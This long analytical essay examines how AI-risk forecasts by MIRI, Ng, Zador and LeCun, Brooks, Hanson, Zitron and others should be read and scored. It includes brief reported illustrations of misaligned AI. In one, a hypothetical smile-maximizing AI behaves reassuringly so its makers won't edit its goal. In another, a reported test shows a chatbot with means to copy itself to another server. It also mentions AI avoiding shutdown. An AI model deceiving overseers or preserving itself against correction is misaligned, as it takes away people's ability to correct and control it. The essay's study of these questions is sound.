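| Soares's talk | 2017 | Specifying a goal and connecting it to the AI are separate tasks | Even a simple task is hard to define formally without side effects |

In the 2007 story, you are in a wheelchair and your mother is trapped in a burning building. You have an Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. You ask it to move her as far as possible from the centre of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each correction still leaves something out, because you also care about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than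 an entire human morality." He added that a message of finite length could describe all the judgements your brain would make, though it would not be short.

Barnett took the remark about your brain to mean that an ordinary person's judgement was the standard, and he read the story as showing how hard it is to put that judgement into a wish. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note above the story complaining that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that his point was about how much information it takes to describe what a superintelligence would have to value, and that the example was not about an AI.

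The story's details support him on understanding. The Outcome Pump has no mind and accepts no English, so it can't fail by misunderstanding the user. It also has a Regret Button, which lets the user reject a bad outcome, but a burning beam kills the user before he can reach it. The device therefore already had a human judge who did not help, which counts against reading the story mainly as a complaint that no such judge was available.

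Yudkowsky's denial that the story is about AI is harder to accept, because the story opens by sorting genies partly by how intelligent they are. In *Seq Rerun The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, MinibearRex reposted an older summary from the forum's wiki, which applied the lesson to asking "a powerful, intelligent being" for something and held that the being must share your entire decision criterion. So at least one reader before the dispute took the story to be about intelligent agents, and also about what they want, as Yudkowsky says it was.

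Yudkowsky's later note is good evidence of what he thinks he meant, but it can't change which forecasts readers could reasonably find in a text from 2007. One commenter argued that someone who read these essays in 2024 has a better idea of what they contain than someone who read them in 2008, and suspected that people overestimate how well they remember the essays.

Yudkowsky's 2016 talk contains both the difficulty of specifying a good goal and the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue it. He imagined programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. It starts by making people happy, then grows smarter and asks whether it may inject them with heroin. The programmers add a penalty for drugs, so the AI plans to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates. By then it can predict that the programmers would object, and it behaves reassuringly so that they won't edit its goal. Bensinger pointed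 out that this AI converses in English and models its makers' psychology, so Yudkowsky can't have been predicting that AI would be bad at either. But the programmers never manage to state a goal they would be happy to see fulfilled, so Barnett has a fair case that Yudkowsky was illustrating the difficulty of specifying a goal as well as the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue it.

Bensinger's 2013 essay is weaker evidence of what MIRI predicted. He wrote it before he worked there, soon after he first learned about the subject. Some of the staff liked it, but that doesn't make it a statement of what the institute predicted. By 2023 he thought some of its points were false or confusingly written, including its apparent assumption that programmers could give an AI a goal they had written themselves. Barnett said he cited the essay mainly because its title had become a slogan in the debate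 and a web search led to the essay.

Bensinger argued that a superintelligent genie should be able to understand a wish for your values to be fulfilled, but that its builders could not ask it what code to write, because it would not exist yet. On that view, whether AI understands people matters less than whether it does so early enough to help its builders.

### One passage, two quotations

Both sides can quote the same page of MIRI's technical agenda. Its section on learning human values describes a superintelligent system that is designed to cure cancer but steals resources and kidnaps people as test subjects. MIRI wrote that the problem would remain even if the system were "smart enough to figure out the intended goals". Similarly, people can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraception. Engineers would therefore have to deliberately build the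 system to pursue the intended goals.

According to the next paragraph, which begins with "However", people's intentions are vague and depend on context, and writing them all out in machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks".

Bensinger quoted the first part of the passage, stopping just before "However", and concluded that MIRI had never treated understanding human goals as an important subproblem of alignment. Barnett used the passage to show that MIRI had expected specifying those goals to be hard. To his credit, he quoted all of it in a footnote, including the sentences Bensinger would later use.

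But the rest of the passage weakens Barnett's case too. MIRI compared values with pictures of cats. Nobody can plausibly write a rule that identifies cats in images, but people can build a system that learns to identify them from examples, and MIRI thought an agent could learn values from training data in a similar way. "Specifying" therefore covers two tasks, writing the function by hand and getting a machine to learn it. GPT-4 is evidence only about learning, because its moral judgements came from training. A reader who stops at "implausible" may score MIRI's statement as a failed prediction and not see that MIRI went on to recommend the general route that developers later took.

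MIRI said only that such learning was possible, not that it was easy. Barnett acknowledged part of this when he wrote that the argument from the complexity of human values mainly shows that AI must learn them and that people shouldn't try to write them in by hand. To show that MIRI was wrong about specifying human values, he therefore needs texts in which it said that learning a usable function would be hard.

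Soares's 2016 paper seems to show what MIRI predicted about human values. Barnett quoted its statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Bensinger replied by restoring the surrounding text, in which Soares asked how engineers could find the part of an AI's world model that represents a person's preferences, connect it to the AI's goals, and keep the connection intact as the model changed. Elsewhere in the paper, Soares described an AI built to make diamonds, whose programmers had taught it to recognize carbon atoms. If the AI later adopts a theory in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no carbon atoms anywhere and no longer prefer any outcome to another. Extracting preferences in this sense is much harder than asking a chatbot whether an outcome is good, so the context favours Bensinger's reading.

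Another sentence in the paper supports Barnett. Soares wrote that learning values requires both a classifier of outcomes, built from examples that people have labelled, and a way to find what the labels refer to in the AI's model of the world. The classifier is close to what Barnett means by a specification. Soares evidently considered it necessary, though he didn't call it the difficult part.

Soares's 2017 talk supports Barnett best of the six texts. In it, Soares described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this fairly realistic for fictional AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. He then divided the critical work into designing a good process for learning values and connecting the resulting objective to the part of the system that chooses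 actions. In 2023, Soares replied that he had never used "value learning" to mean getting an AI to understand people's values, and had meant getting it to act towards what they value. But the talk treated the connection to the AI's choices as a separate task, so "value learning" can't easily have covered all of the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue those values.

Bensinger, who had helped with MIRI's main write-ups of the cauldron example, said that it illustrated a gap in the theory of rational agents, because nobody could write a simple formal description of an optimizer that fills a bucket without serious side effects. He added that they had never thought of treating a real machine's ability to fill a bucket as a test.

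### Whose values, and how well specified

When questioned further, Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered a function like Barnett's an important part of the alignment problem. Barnett replied by citing a page he assumed Yudkowsky had written on Arbital, a reference site on alignment. The page described the ideal as a function that takes a purely physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value". Having such a function "probably solves the whole problem", and as of 2017 nobody had made a formal proposal that survived criticism. This is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's statement.

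However, the function on that page has to do much more than GPT-4 does. It takes physics as input rather than text, and it returns human value "in all its glory", whereas Barnett asks only for the judgement of an ordinary person. One commenter who had read the whole thread thought the two sides were using different definitions of "human values". Barnett and most commenters meant what people say when someone asks about their values. MIRI meant something nearer to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. A chatbot can do well by the first definition without giving us much evidence about the second.

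Bensinger also asked what we gain from an AI that judges outcomes as well as a person, since engineers could always have asked a person. If human judgement had been all that was missing, the problem would never have looked hard. Barnett replied that having the function in a computer was considerably more valuable, and others pointed out that a person is too slow and too poorly informed to check each of an AI's decisions. These are good reasons to welcome GPT-4, but they don't show that MIRI's researchers had been waiting for such a function.

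To defend his lower standard, Barnett cited a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky said that by "alignment" he did not mean perfect agreement with human values. This was inconsistent, because Barnett had told another commenter that arguments missing from MIRI's writing before 2018 were mostly outside his subject, and the same cutoff should apply to texts that support his own case. Another Arbital page, about AI built only for limited tasks, was a better source. Barnett read it as showing that, at least as late as 2015, people still considered it hard to pick out what matters from training data, even for an AI of that kind.

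Both sides used loose terms. Bensinger said that MIRI had reluctantly adopted "value specification" in 2014 as a name for the part of the alignment problem that would remain once people could reliably make an AI maximize diamonds. He said its researchers considered this part "smallish but nontrivial". Barnett wrote that MIRI had called the problem hard, "or at least non-trivial". The weaker wording is easier to support with quotations, but GPT-4's success is then little evidence against it, because a non-trivial problem can still be solved with years of research and a great deal of computing power.

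### Rules for choosing within one author's work

A fair reader of a large body of work needs a rule that would be acceptable before anyone knows which side it helps.

Technical papers should usually count for more than talks, and talks for more than parables. A paper has room to define terms and state conditions, and an institute can hardly disown a research agenda it published under its own name. A storyteller has to simplify, and one commenter suggested that MIRI's choice of approachable examples had caused much of the trouble. This ranking is less suitable for a historian, because a vivid story may have shaped more people's beliefs than any agenda. It also may not settle what MIRI predicted, since the agenda and Soares's paper rank highest and each contains sentences that support both sides.

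Repeated claims should count for more than single ones. Yudkowsky said many times that human values are complex, and he once listed this among five theses from which he inferred that making AI friendly would be an added difficulty. Barnett had weaker evidence when a commenter asked him for proof that Yudkowsky had expected AI to understand human concepts only around the time it became superintelligent. He cited a 2010 exchange in which someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied that this was well said. Barnett claimed only that the exchange gave "some support", and Bensinger called the evidence extremely tenuous. Another commenter pointed out that the original remark was part of a comparison with chess programs, along with a guess that getting from English to control of the Earth would take no more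 than a few decades. An approving reply to someone else's aphorism, found by searching years of comments, is very weak evidence, as the earlier calculation about found quotations would suggest.

Readers should also prefer whole passages to single sentences. Bensinger didn't do this when he quoted the agenda, though he pointed out a similar mistake by Barnett. Barnett had quoted Soares's remark about ensuring that "the objectives we've specified are correct" as if it explained a diagram, but the remark came from the start of the talk and introduced a quotation from Stuart Russell.

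Another precaution is to use the author's own categories. In a later exchange under the 2007 story, Barnett said it was about "outer alignment", the modern term for choosing the right objective, as opposed to "inner alignment", which means getting the AI to adopt that objective. Yudkowsky objected that someone else had invented the distinction years later and that he had never considered it a clean one. Barnett replied that he was using the term only as a description. That is legitimate, but if Yudkowsky didn't divide the problem this way, he may not have had a separate view about how hard each part would be.

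Readers learn little from even a repeated claim until someone says what would have counted against it. One commenter argued that even if human values are complex, GPT-4's ability to describe them should not have surprised anyone. Yudkowsky had traced human values to the genome, which limits how complex they can be, and the commenter estimated that GPT-4 is about a thousand times larger than the genome. On this view, it would have been surprising if a model much smaller than the genome had made accurate moral judgements.

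Bensinger volunteered the clearest failed expectation in the dispute. In 2023 he said that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it could match humans in general science. Barnett guessed that this was why specifying human values had looked so hard to them, because an AI that learns to understand language only just before it becomes dangerous arrives too late to help. Bensinger was recalling his past expectations, but people rarely invent recollections that count against them.

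Under these rules, MIRI predicted that nobody would manage to write out human values by hand, which GPT-4 doesn't contradict. MIRI did not predict that capable AI would fail to understand people. The evidence also supports a weaker version of Barnett's claim, that MIRI regarded learning a usable function as an unsolved part of the problem and expected less help from language models than they have given. The evidence does not show that MIRI thought most of the danger lay in that part.

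### From three people to a camp

Barnett treated Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger almost as if they held a single view. He acknowledged in a footnote that each had his own nuanced views, but said they had expressed broadly similar ones on this subject. Their replies partly support him. Yudkowsky wrote about what "MIRI" is always talking about, and Bensinger said "we" and vouched for the other two after working with them for ten years.

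The three agreed more clearly about getting an AI to pursue human values than about specifying those values. Yudkowsky insisted that MIRI was "in every instance" talking about an AI's preferences, while Bensinger conceded that specification had been a small, separately named part of the problem. A reader can fairly attribute a claim to all three if each of them made it or if MIRI published it as an institute. MIRI's agenda meets that standard, but Yudkowsky's 2007 story and an essay Bensinger wrote before he joined the staff do not.

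Older records also show differences inside MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker explaining MIRI's work said that Yudkowsky's probability was more concentrated on certain developments, while his own was more spread out. The two therefore turned to technical research for somewhat different reasons. A participant in the same conversation thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower algorithms. Such a system would be very different from the AI that some readers think MIRI expected, in which programmers write the goals line by line.

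Barnett later widened the claim. A year after the post, he called it a mistake to have framed it as a reply to MIRI, and restated his main point as one about a common belief among people theorizing about AI safety around 2015. That may be true, but establishing it would require texts by others in that group, not just the six by people connected with MIRI.

The link between MIRI and Bostrom is mostly a citation. When MIRI's agenda says that engineers must build a system to pursue the intended goals, it cites *Superintelligence*. That is a reason to think MIRI and Bostrom agreed about getting a system to pursue those goals, but a reader has to consult Bostrom's book to learn how hard he expected it to be to specify them.

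Barnett's finding bears more directly on what Russell, who was outside MIRI, said about specifying human values. In the passage that Soares quoted in 2017, Russell gave two reasons for concern, one of which was that the values of the human race are "(at best) very difficult to pin down". But the values of the whole human race cover more than the judgement of one ordinary person, so GPT-4 may have met Barnett's standard without meeting Russell's.

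Christiano is the hardest of the three to include. Barnett credited him with an early proposal for solving this part of the problem by building an AI that chooses actions its overseer would approve of. Barnett also guessed that Christiano's predictions about supervising AI would have turned out better than Yudkowsky's. Someone who scores the pessimists on MIRI's texts alone would accuse Christiano of underestimating a solution he had been trying to build.

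## Who speaks for the skeptics and optimists

The choice of exemplar matters as much for skeptics and optimists as it does for pessimists, who object when a critic judges them all by Yudkowsky. In a passage on Quotewise, the physicist Max Tegmark picked Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars as the eloquent statement of "the techno-skeptic position". Ng meant that dangerous AI was very far away. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and AI, credits "optimists" with a different argument, from Zador and LeCun's 2019 essay, that even superintelligent machines would obey us.

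### Ng's remark about Mars

Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu when he gave the 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, he replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and the interviewer noted that this didn't answer the question. Ng then said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was too far off for him to know how to work on it productively. This is capability skepticism, since he allowed that the danger might be real one day and didn't address whether people could control such a machine.

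Ng's remark about Mars changed as he repeated it. In the interview, he compared *working* on the problem to working on overpopulation on Mars. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that at a conference in March 2016 he compared *worrying* about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A person could accept the earlier version as advice about one researcher's time and still want somebody to worry. Readers of the interview were already arguing about this in a 2015 forum thread, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"). One commenter thought Ng had said only that he saw no productive way to work on the problem. Another thought that he was calling it ridiculous by comparing it to something absurd.

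Ng's own written version supports the second reading. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he saw no "realistic path" to AI threatening humanity and complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to spend resources on a nonexistent problem.

None of these versions contains much that a reader could score. Ng qualified "hundreds of years" with "I don't know", and he repeated roughly the same range to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). His more useful observation, in the written answer, was that nearly all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which needs data that people have labelled, and that the supply of such data held it back. He was excited about unsupervised learning, which can use far more data because it needs no labels. Language models later acquired most of their abilities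 by predicting unlabelled text, so Ng had identified both an important bottleneck and a way past it. He also wrote that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. Someone who knows only the joke would miss both the observation and this caveat.

### Zador and LeCun on the drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019), Zador and LeCun argued that animals want to survive because natural selection gave them that instinct. AI did not evolve this way, they argued, so its intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it". They noted that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. They concluded from this and similar cases that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The article makes no forecast of when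 human-level AI will arrive.

Zador and LeCun's essay ends by imagining a third world war between armies of superintelligent robots that are still under human command. The essay is therefore optimistic about alignment, and very capable AI could arrive tomorrow without contradicting it. Zador and LeCun expected harm from weapons and lost jobs, but thought people would be to blame.

Many pessimists, however, never based their predictions on an instinct to dominate. When Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) asked the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton whether a chatbot has a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realize it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. His example was a test in which a chatbot had instructions to pursue its goal at all costs and details of how it might copy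 itself to another server. The test provides little evidence about instincts, but it bears on Zador and LeCun's conclusion because a machine that protects itself in order to finish a task could be as hard to switch off as one that fears death. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, still takes the optimists' side.

LeCun can also represent skepticism about AI capabilities. A commenter in the 2015 thread about Ng summarized a talk in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near, that important issues would arise once it was, and that people should discuss those issues but not act yet. If AI advances quickly, a reader who relies on that talk will call LeCun wrong, while one who relies on the 2019 essay will judge him by how the AI behaves.

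### Brooks's dated forecasts

Rodney Brooks attached dates to his forecasts, which is unusual in either camp. On 1 January 2018, he published tables of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In others, he gave a year by which it would happen, or wrote "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He expected no robot that seemed as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He also wrote that AI was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, and admitted that he had made the number up.

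In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his forecasts had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settled seven more of them ahead of their dates. One was about robots that physically help the elderly, and another was about robots that carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door. He had expected neither before 2028, and nobody had convincingly demonstrated either. That left 19 forecasts open across the three subjects, seven of them about AI and robotics.

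Brooks deserves credit for publishing a list that others can check. Still, a "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right, because it succeeds if the event happens any time after the stated date or never. Brooks now considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, but still expects to mark them as "not wrong". Suppose someone lists 20 inventions that each have a 3% chance of appearing in any given year, and predicts for each that it won't appear within two years. Each forecast has a 0.97² ≈ 94% chance of being right, so about 19 of the 20 should succeed, even though the forecaster knows only that inventions usually take a long time to appear.

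Brooks also marks his own work, and his judgment can decide whether a prediction counts as correct. He had predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that thing, though he admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the thing would be. A stricter marker could call this a miss, because large language models are deep learning. A commenter on the original post, whom Brooks addressed as Yann, had suggested replacing "deep learning" with "supervised learning" throughout, because the general idea of deep learning was not going away. That change would have made the forecast much better.

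On the other hand, Brooks was strict in judging his prediction about conversational agents. He had expected that by 2025 people would be using one that kept track of long-term context and didn't fall into recognizable patterns. He decided that chatbots' memory was still inadequate and that he had been too optimistic, though many people would say that chatbots had met his description.

The list's omissions matter more for AI risk. Of its 14 entries on AI and robotics, six are about what academics, journalists or investors would say or believe, and most of the others are about robots. In his most relevant sentence, which has no date, Brooks says that AI will consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", rather than a general intelligence that can suddenly do all sorts of things. The list also has no entry for programming, although Brooks (2017) had argued that AI was far from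 improving itself because no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Luu reports in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that by 2026 a few minutes of human time were enough to get AI to build a text-search engine that would probably once have cost more than a million dollars. Brooks's description may have been accurate in 2017, but he was mistaken if he thought it would stay accurate for long.

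The list expresses capability skepticism, but Brooks's 2017 essay also contains some alignment optimism. It argues that any machine clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had set would also understand the problems it was causing them. MIRI's researchers would agree, but wouldn't expect that understanding to stop the machine. They had already replied to Brooks in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), whose title separates what AI will want from when it will arrive.

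### Hanson's dispersed progress

Robin Hanson argued that AI would progress gradually, but also that it could transform the economy. In a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he suggested that intelligent machines might make the world economy double in a week to a month, compared with about 15 years at the time. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he denied that one project could leap so far ahead that it took over the world. He expected many teams to make many small improvements and to trade or copy one another's work.

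Other texts by Hanson give different impressions. In 2012 he wrote as a capability skeptic. He reported asking AI researchers how far their subfields had come towards human-level ability in 20 years, and they typically answered 5–10%. At a constant rate, getting all the way there would take 200 to 400 years. "Prefer Law To Values" (2009) argues that people should rely more on laws that let them live peacefully with robots than on giving robots the right values. Hanson wasn't an alignment optimist in the usual sense, because he thought people could live alongside machines that did not fully share their aims.

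Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content has held up well, but in 2008 he also praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, and AI later acquired most of its knowledge in other ways. Whether this counts as a hit or a miss for Hanson depends on whether the reader scores the principle or the example.

Gradual progress can also support optimism about alignment. *Apocalypse AI* (Shermer, 2017) argues that slow, incremental development leaves plenty of time to build fail-safe systems. This argument would be weaker if AI advanced quickly. Shermer also took comfort from the fact that no prediction of apocalypse has ever come true. That is less reassuring for extinction, because nobody would be left to record that a prediction had come true.

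| Writer | Main text | What it predicts | Reason for optimism | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Interview, 2015 | Dangerous AI may be centuries away | Capability skepticism | Human-level AI within decades |
| Zador and LeCun | Essay, 2019 | Even superintelligent machines will obey people | Alignment optimism | Capable AI that resists control |
| Brooks | Dated list, 2018 | Narrow systems for a long time, and slow progress in robotics | Capability skepticism | Robots or general AI well before his dates |
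| Hanson | Debate, 2008 | Many teams advance together | Power stays dispersed | One project far ahead of all others |

### Luu's examination of Ed Zitron

People now cite another skeptic more than any of these four. Luu examined the record of Ed Zitron, a fierce critic of the AI business, because Zitron was the most widely cited AI skeptic that Luu had seen. Critics of the pessimists choose Yudkowsky for the same reason.

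Luu began after seeing a list of Zitron's failed predictions on a Reddit forum for people who want faster AI progress. He couldn't tell whether the poster had chosen the predictions fairly, so he asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, without specifying hits or misses, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He overruled ChatGPT where he thought it had misread Zitron, usually in ways that made Zitron look worse, and he dropped unfalsifiable predictions. For his earlier study of futurists, he had read whole books and generally stopped once an author became repetitive. He said that method would have ended this study after a few predictions.

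He found that roughly all of Zitron's predictions that could be checked by then were wrong, and that the reasoning behind them was wrong too. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue then rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion. Zitron also thought Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive deserved to be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron had also argued in 2024 that AI already made things up as rarely as it ever would, so its performance could not improve much further.

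Luu also left out a prediction that came true. Zitron had said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. The Reddit poster had wrongly counted this as a miss. Luu excluded it because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other, and he warned that near-certainties like this can distort a score. Suppose a forecaster makes ten bold predictions with 99% confidence and all of them fail. Each gets a Brier score of 0.99² ≈ 0.98, which is almost the worst possible. If the forecaster adds 990 correct statements made with 99.99% confidence, the average falls to about 0.01, far better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything, even though the bold predictions are no better than before.

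Luu expected his post to contain several errors, and he corrected one after a reader pointed out that a prediction he thought was about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* accepts his findings but calls it regrettable that the media give Zitron the role of AI skeptic when there are far better-qualified critics. Luu recommended a critic with sounder reasoning and a much smaller audience.

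Even a perfect examination of Zitron would tell us very little about the optimists of the 2010s, so a pessimist could not refute them by refuting him. The failed predictions Luu discusses come from 2024 and later, when AI was already a large business, and many are about revenue, users and company failures. Whether an AI company makes money doesn't show whether its technology is dangerous. Zitron also attacks AI companies as harmful, so he is not an optimist about the industry. His claim that models would stop improving is capability skepticism, but he made it after seeing ChatGPT, whereas Ng and Brooks were judging the AI of 2015 and 2018.

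### Etzioni's poll

A poll avoids the problem of choosing one person, provided its questions address the point in dispute. Etzioni's 2016 article in MIT Technology Review was headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". He had polled the 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a group of eminent researchers, and 80 replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought we would achieve it.

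| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two groups together and reported that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that November, under the headline "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's 92.5% included one of the best-known pessimists. Bostrom, too, thought that expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell cited an earlier survey by Bostrom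 and a colleague that had asked about consequences. More than half of its respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

Their objection refutes the headline. Someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years and thinks it will probably kill everyone would have given the same answer as someone who expects it in 300 years and isn't worried at all. Only the 20 respondents who said "never", a quarter of the total, had clearly ruled out a threat from superintelligence.

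The poll is still useful as a record of timelines. It dates from before 2020, Etzioni did not choose the respondents for their opinions, and his article reported every answer. No respondent expected superintelligence within ten years, and AI had not met Bostrom's demanding definition by the end of that period in 2026. That is the only prediction in the poll that can be checked so far, and it was right, but it doesn't distinguish the optimists from Russell.

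### Superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to testing both timing and danger. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks. Most of the superforecasters had earned that title by ranking in roughly the most accurate 2% in earlier tournaments on world politics, so the institute had picked them for their records and not for their opinions on AI. They were much less worried than the AI experts, giving a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, against the experts' 3%.

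They also expected AI to progress far more slowly than it did. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was about $35 million, although Cotra had publicly predicted billion-dollar runs by 2025. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, while the tournament was still going on. Altman's figure may include more than the computing for the final run, so the exact size of the error is uncertain.

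The olympiad forecast was a clearer miss. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top secondary-school students, was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. In its 2025 accuracy analysis, the institute reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. The likelihood ratio is 8.6 / 2.3 ≈ 3.7 in the experts' favour. Across four measures of AI progress, including the olympiad, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

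Across all the questions that had resolved, most of which were not about AI, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the preceding result alone is not enough to conclude that the more worried group had shown better judgement. The institute also found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on those questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

The tournament began in 2022, so it isn't evidence of what optimists predicted before 2020. But it shows that people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects were still underestimating AI in 2022, which makes Ng's and Brooks's caution look less like personal stubbornness.

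### What a missed capability forecast refutes

A low estimate of risk doesn't reveal which kind of optimism produced it. Treat the risk as the chance that very capable AI arrives this century, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Two people with opposite views can then report the same number:

| | Chance of very capable AI | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Overall risk |
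|---|---|---|---|
| Capability skeptic | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Alignment optimist | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The capability skeptic and the alignment optimist both start with an estimate of 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If very capable AI arrives and nothing else changes, the skeptic's estimate rises to 20%, while the optimist's rises only to 0.5%. That event would therefore seriously weaken Ng's argument but barely affect Zador and LeCun's.

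Capabilities forecasts still bear indirectly on alignment forecasts. If someone who has made both kinds was badly wrong about capabilities, that is a reason to trust their judgement about alignment somewhat less. Fast progress also weakens the case of alignment optimists who, like Shermer, were counting on a long time to find and fix problems.

The institute's 2024 study, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", suggests that capabilities are not always the main source of disagreement. In it, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, looked for the reasons they disagreed. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at most cognitive work by then. Dividing each group's risk by 0.9 gives a rough chance of catastrophe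 if such AI arrives, about 22% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the skeptics. Almost all of the gap therefore comes from different expectations about what happens after capable AI exists.

Weeks of discussion hardly changed either group's views. One of the best short-term tests they found was whether, before 2030, independent evaluators would judge an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time.

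One skeptic reportedly said that even a risk of 0.1% to 1% was frightening. A 0.12% chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people now alive means an expected loss of nearly ten million lives. So someone who thinks the threat is small can still want researchers to work on it, which Ng was not recommending in 2015.

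## How the choice of texts reverses the verdict

Garfinkel compared Yudkowsky's early forecasts with what happened and judged his record unfavorably. In 2025 a commenter on the forum LessWrong reached a favorable verdict by comparing him with the AI experts of his day.

### Rival standards for one author

The commenter argued that a calm observer of AI progress should have given AGI more than a 10% chance of arriving within 50 years, and that nearly all academics had ridiculed or ignored the idea. As evidence, the commenter recalled that in some interviews with AI experts about 15 years earlier, only Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, agreed with Yudkowsky that AGI might come within our lifetimes, while a dozen others called the question unknowable or denied that AGI was possible. The commenter concluded that Yudkowsky had earned a lot of "Bayes points", the forum's slang for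 the credit someone gets by giving a higher probability than their rivals to something that then happens.

That kind of credit depends on what the rivals predicted. Suppose Yudkowsky had given AGI an 80% chance of arriving within 50 years, and it arrives in that time. Against a rival who said 5%, the likelihood ratio in his favour is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. Against a rival who said 50%, the same forecast gives a ratio of only 1.6.

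The commenter was probably remembering interviews that Alexander Kruel began in 2011, but the typical answer in them didn't rule out AGI in our lifetimes. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, Kruel asked 37 people when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Twenty gave full numerical answers, and their median dates were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%.

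The commenter may still remember the other 17 correctly. People who think the date is unknowable won't give one, so a median of the dates given leaves out the people the commenter had in mind. The sample was also unusual. AI Impacts classed 10 of the 27 people with detailed enough answers as AGI researchers, who had chosen to work on AGI and presumably thought it achievable. The interviewees listed in *Interview series on risks from AI* include the statistician Larry Wasserman, the mathematician Timothy Gowers, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Another commenter in the 2025 thread gave Legg's median date as 2028, so Schmidhuber was probably not alone.

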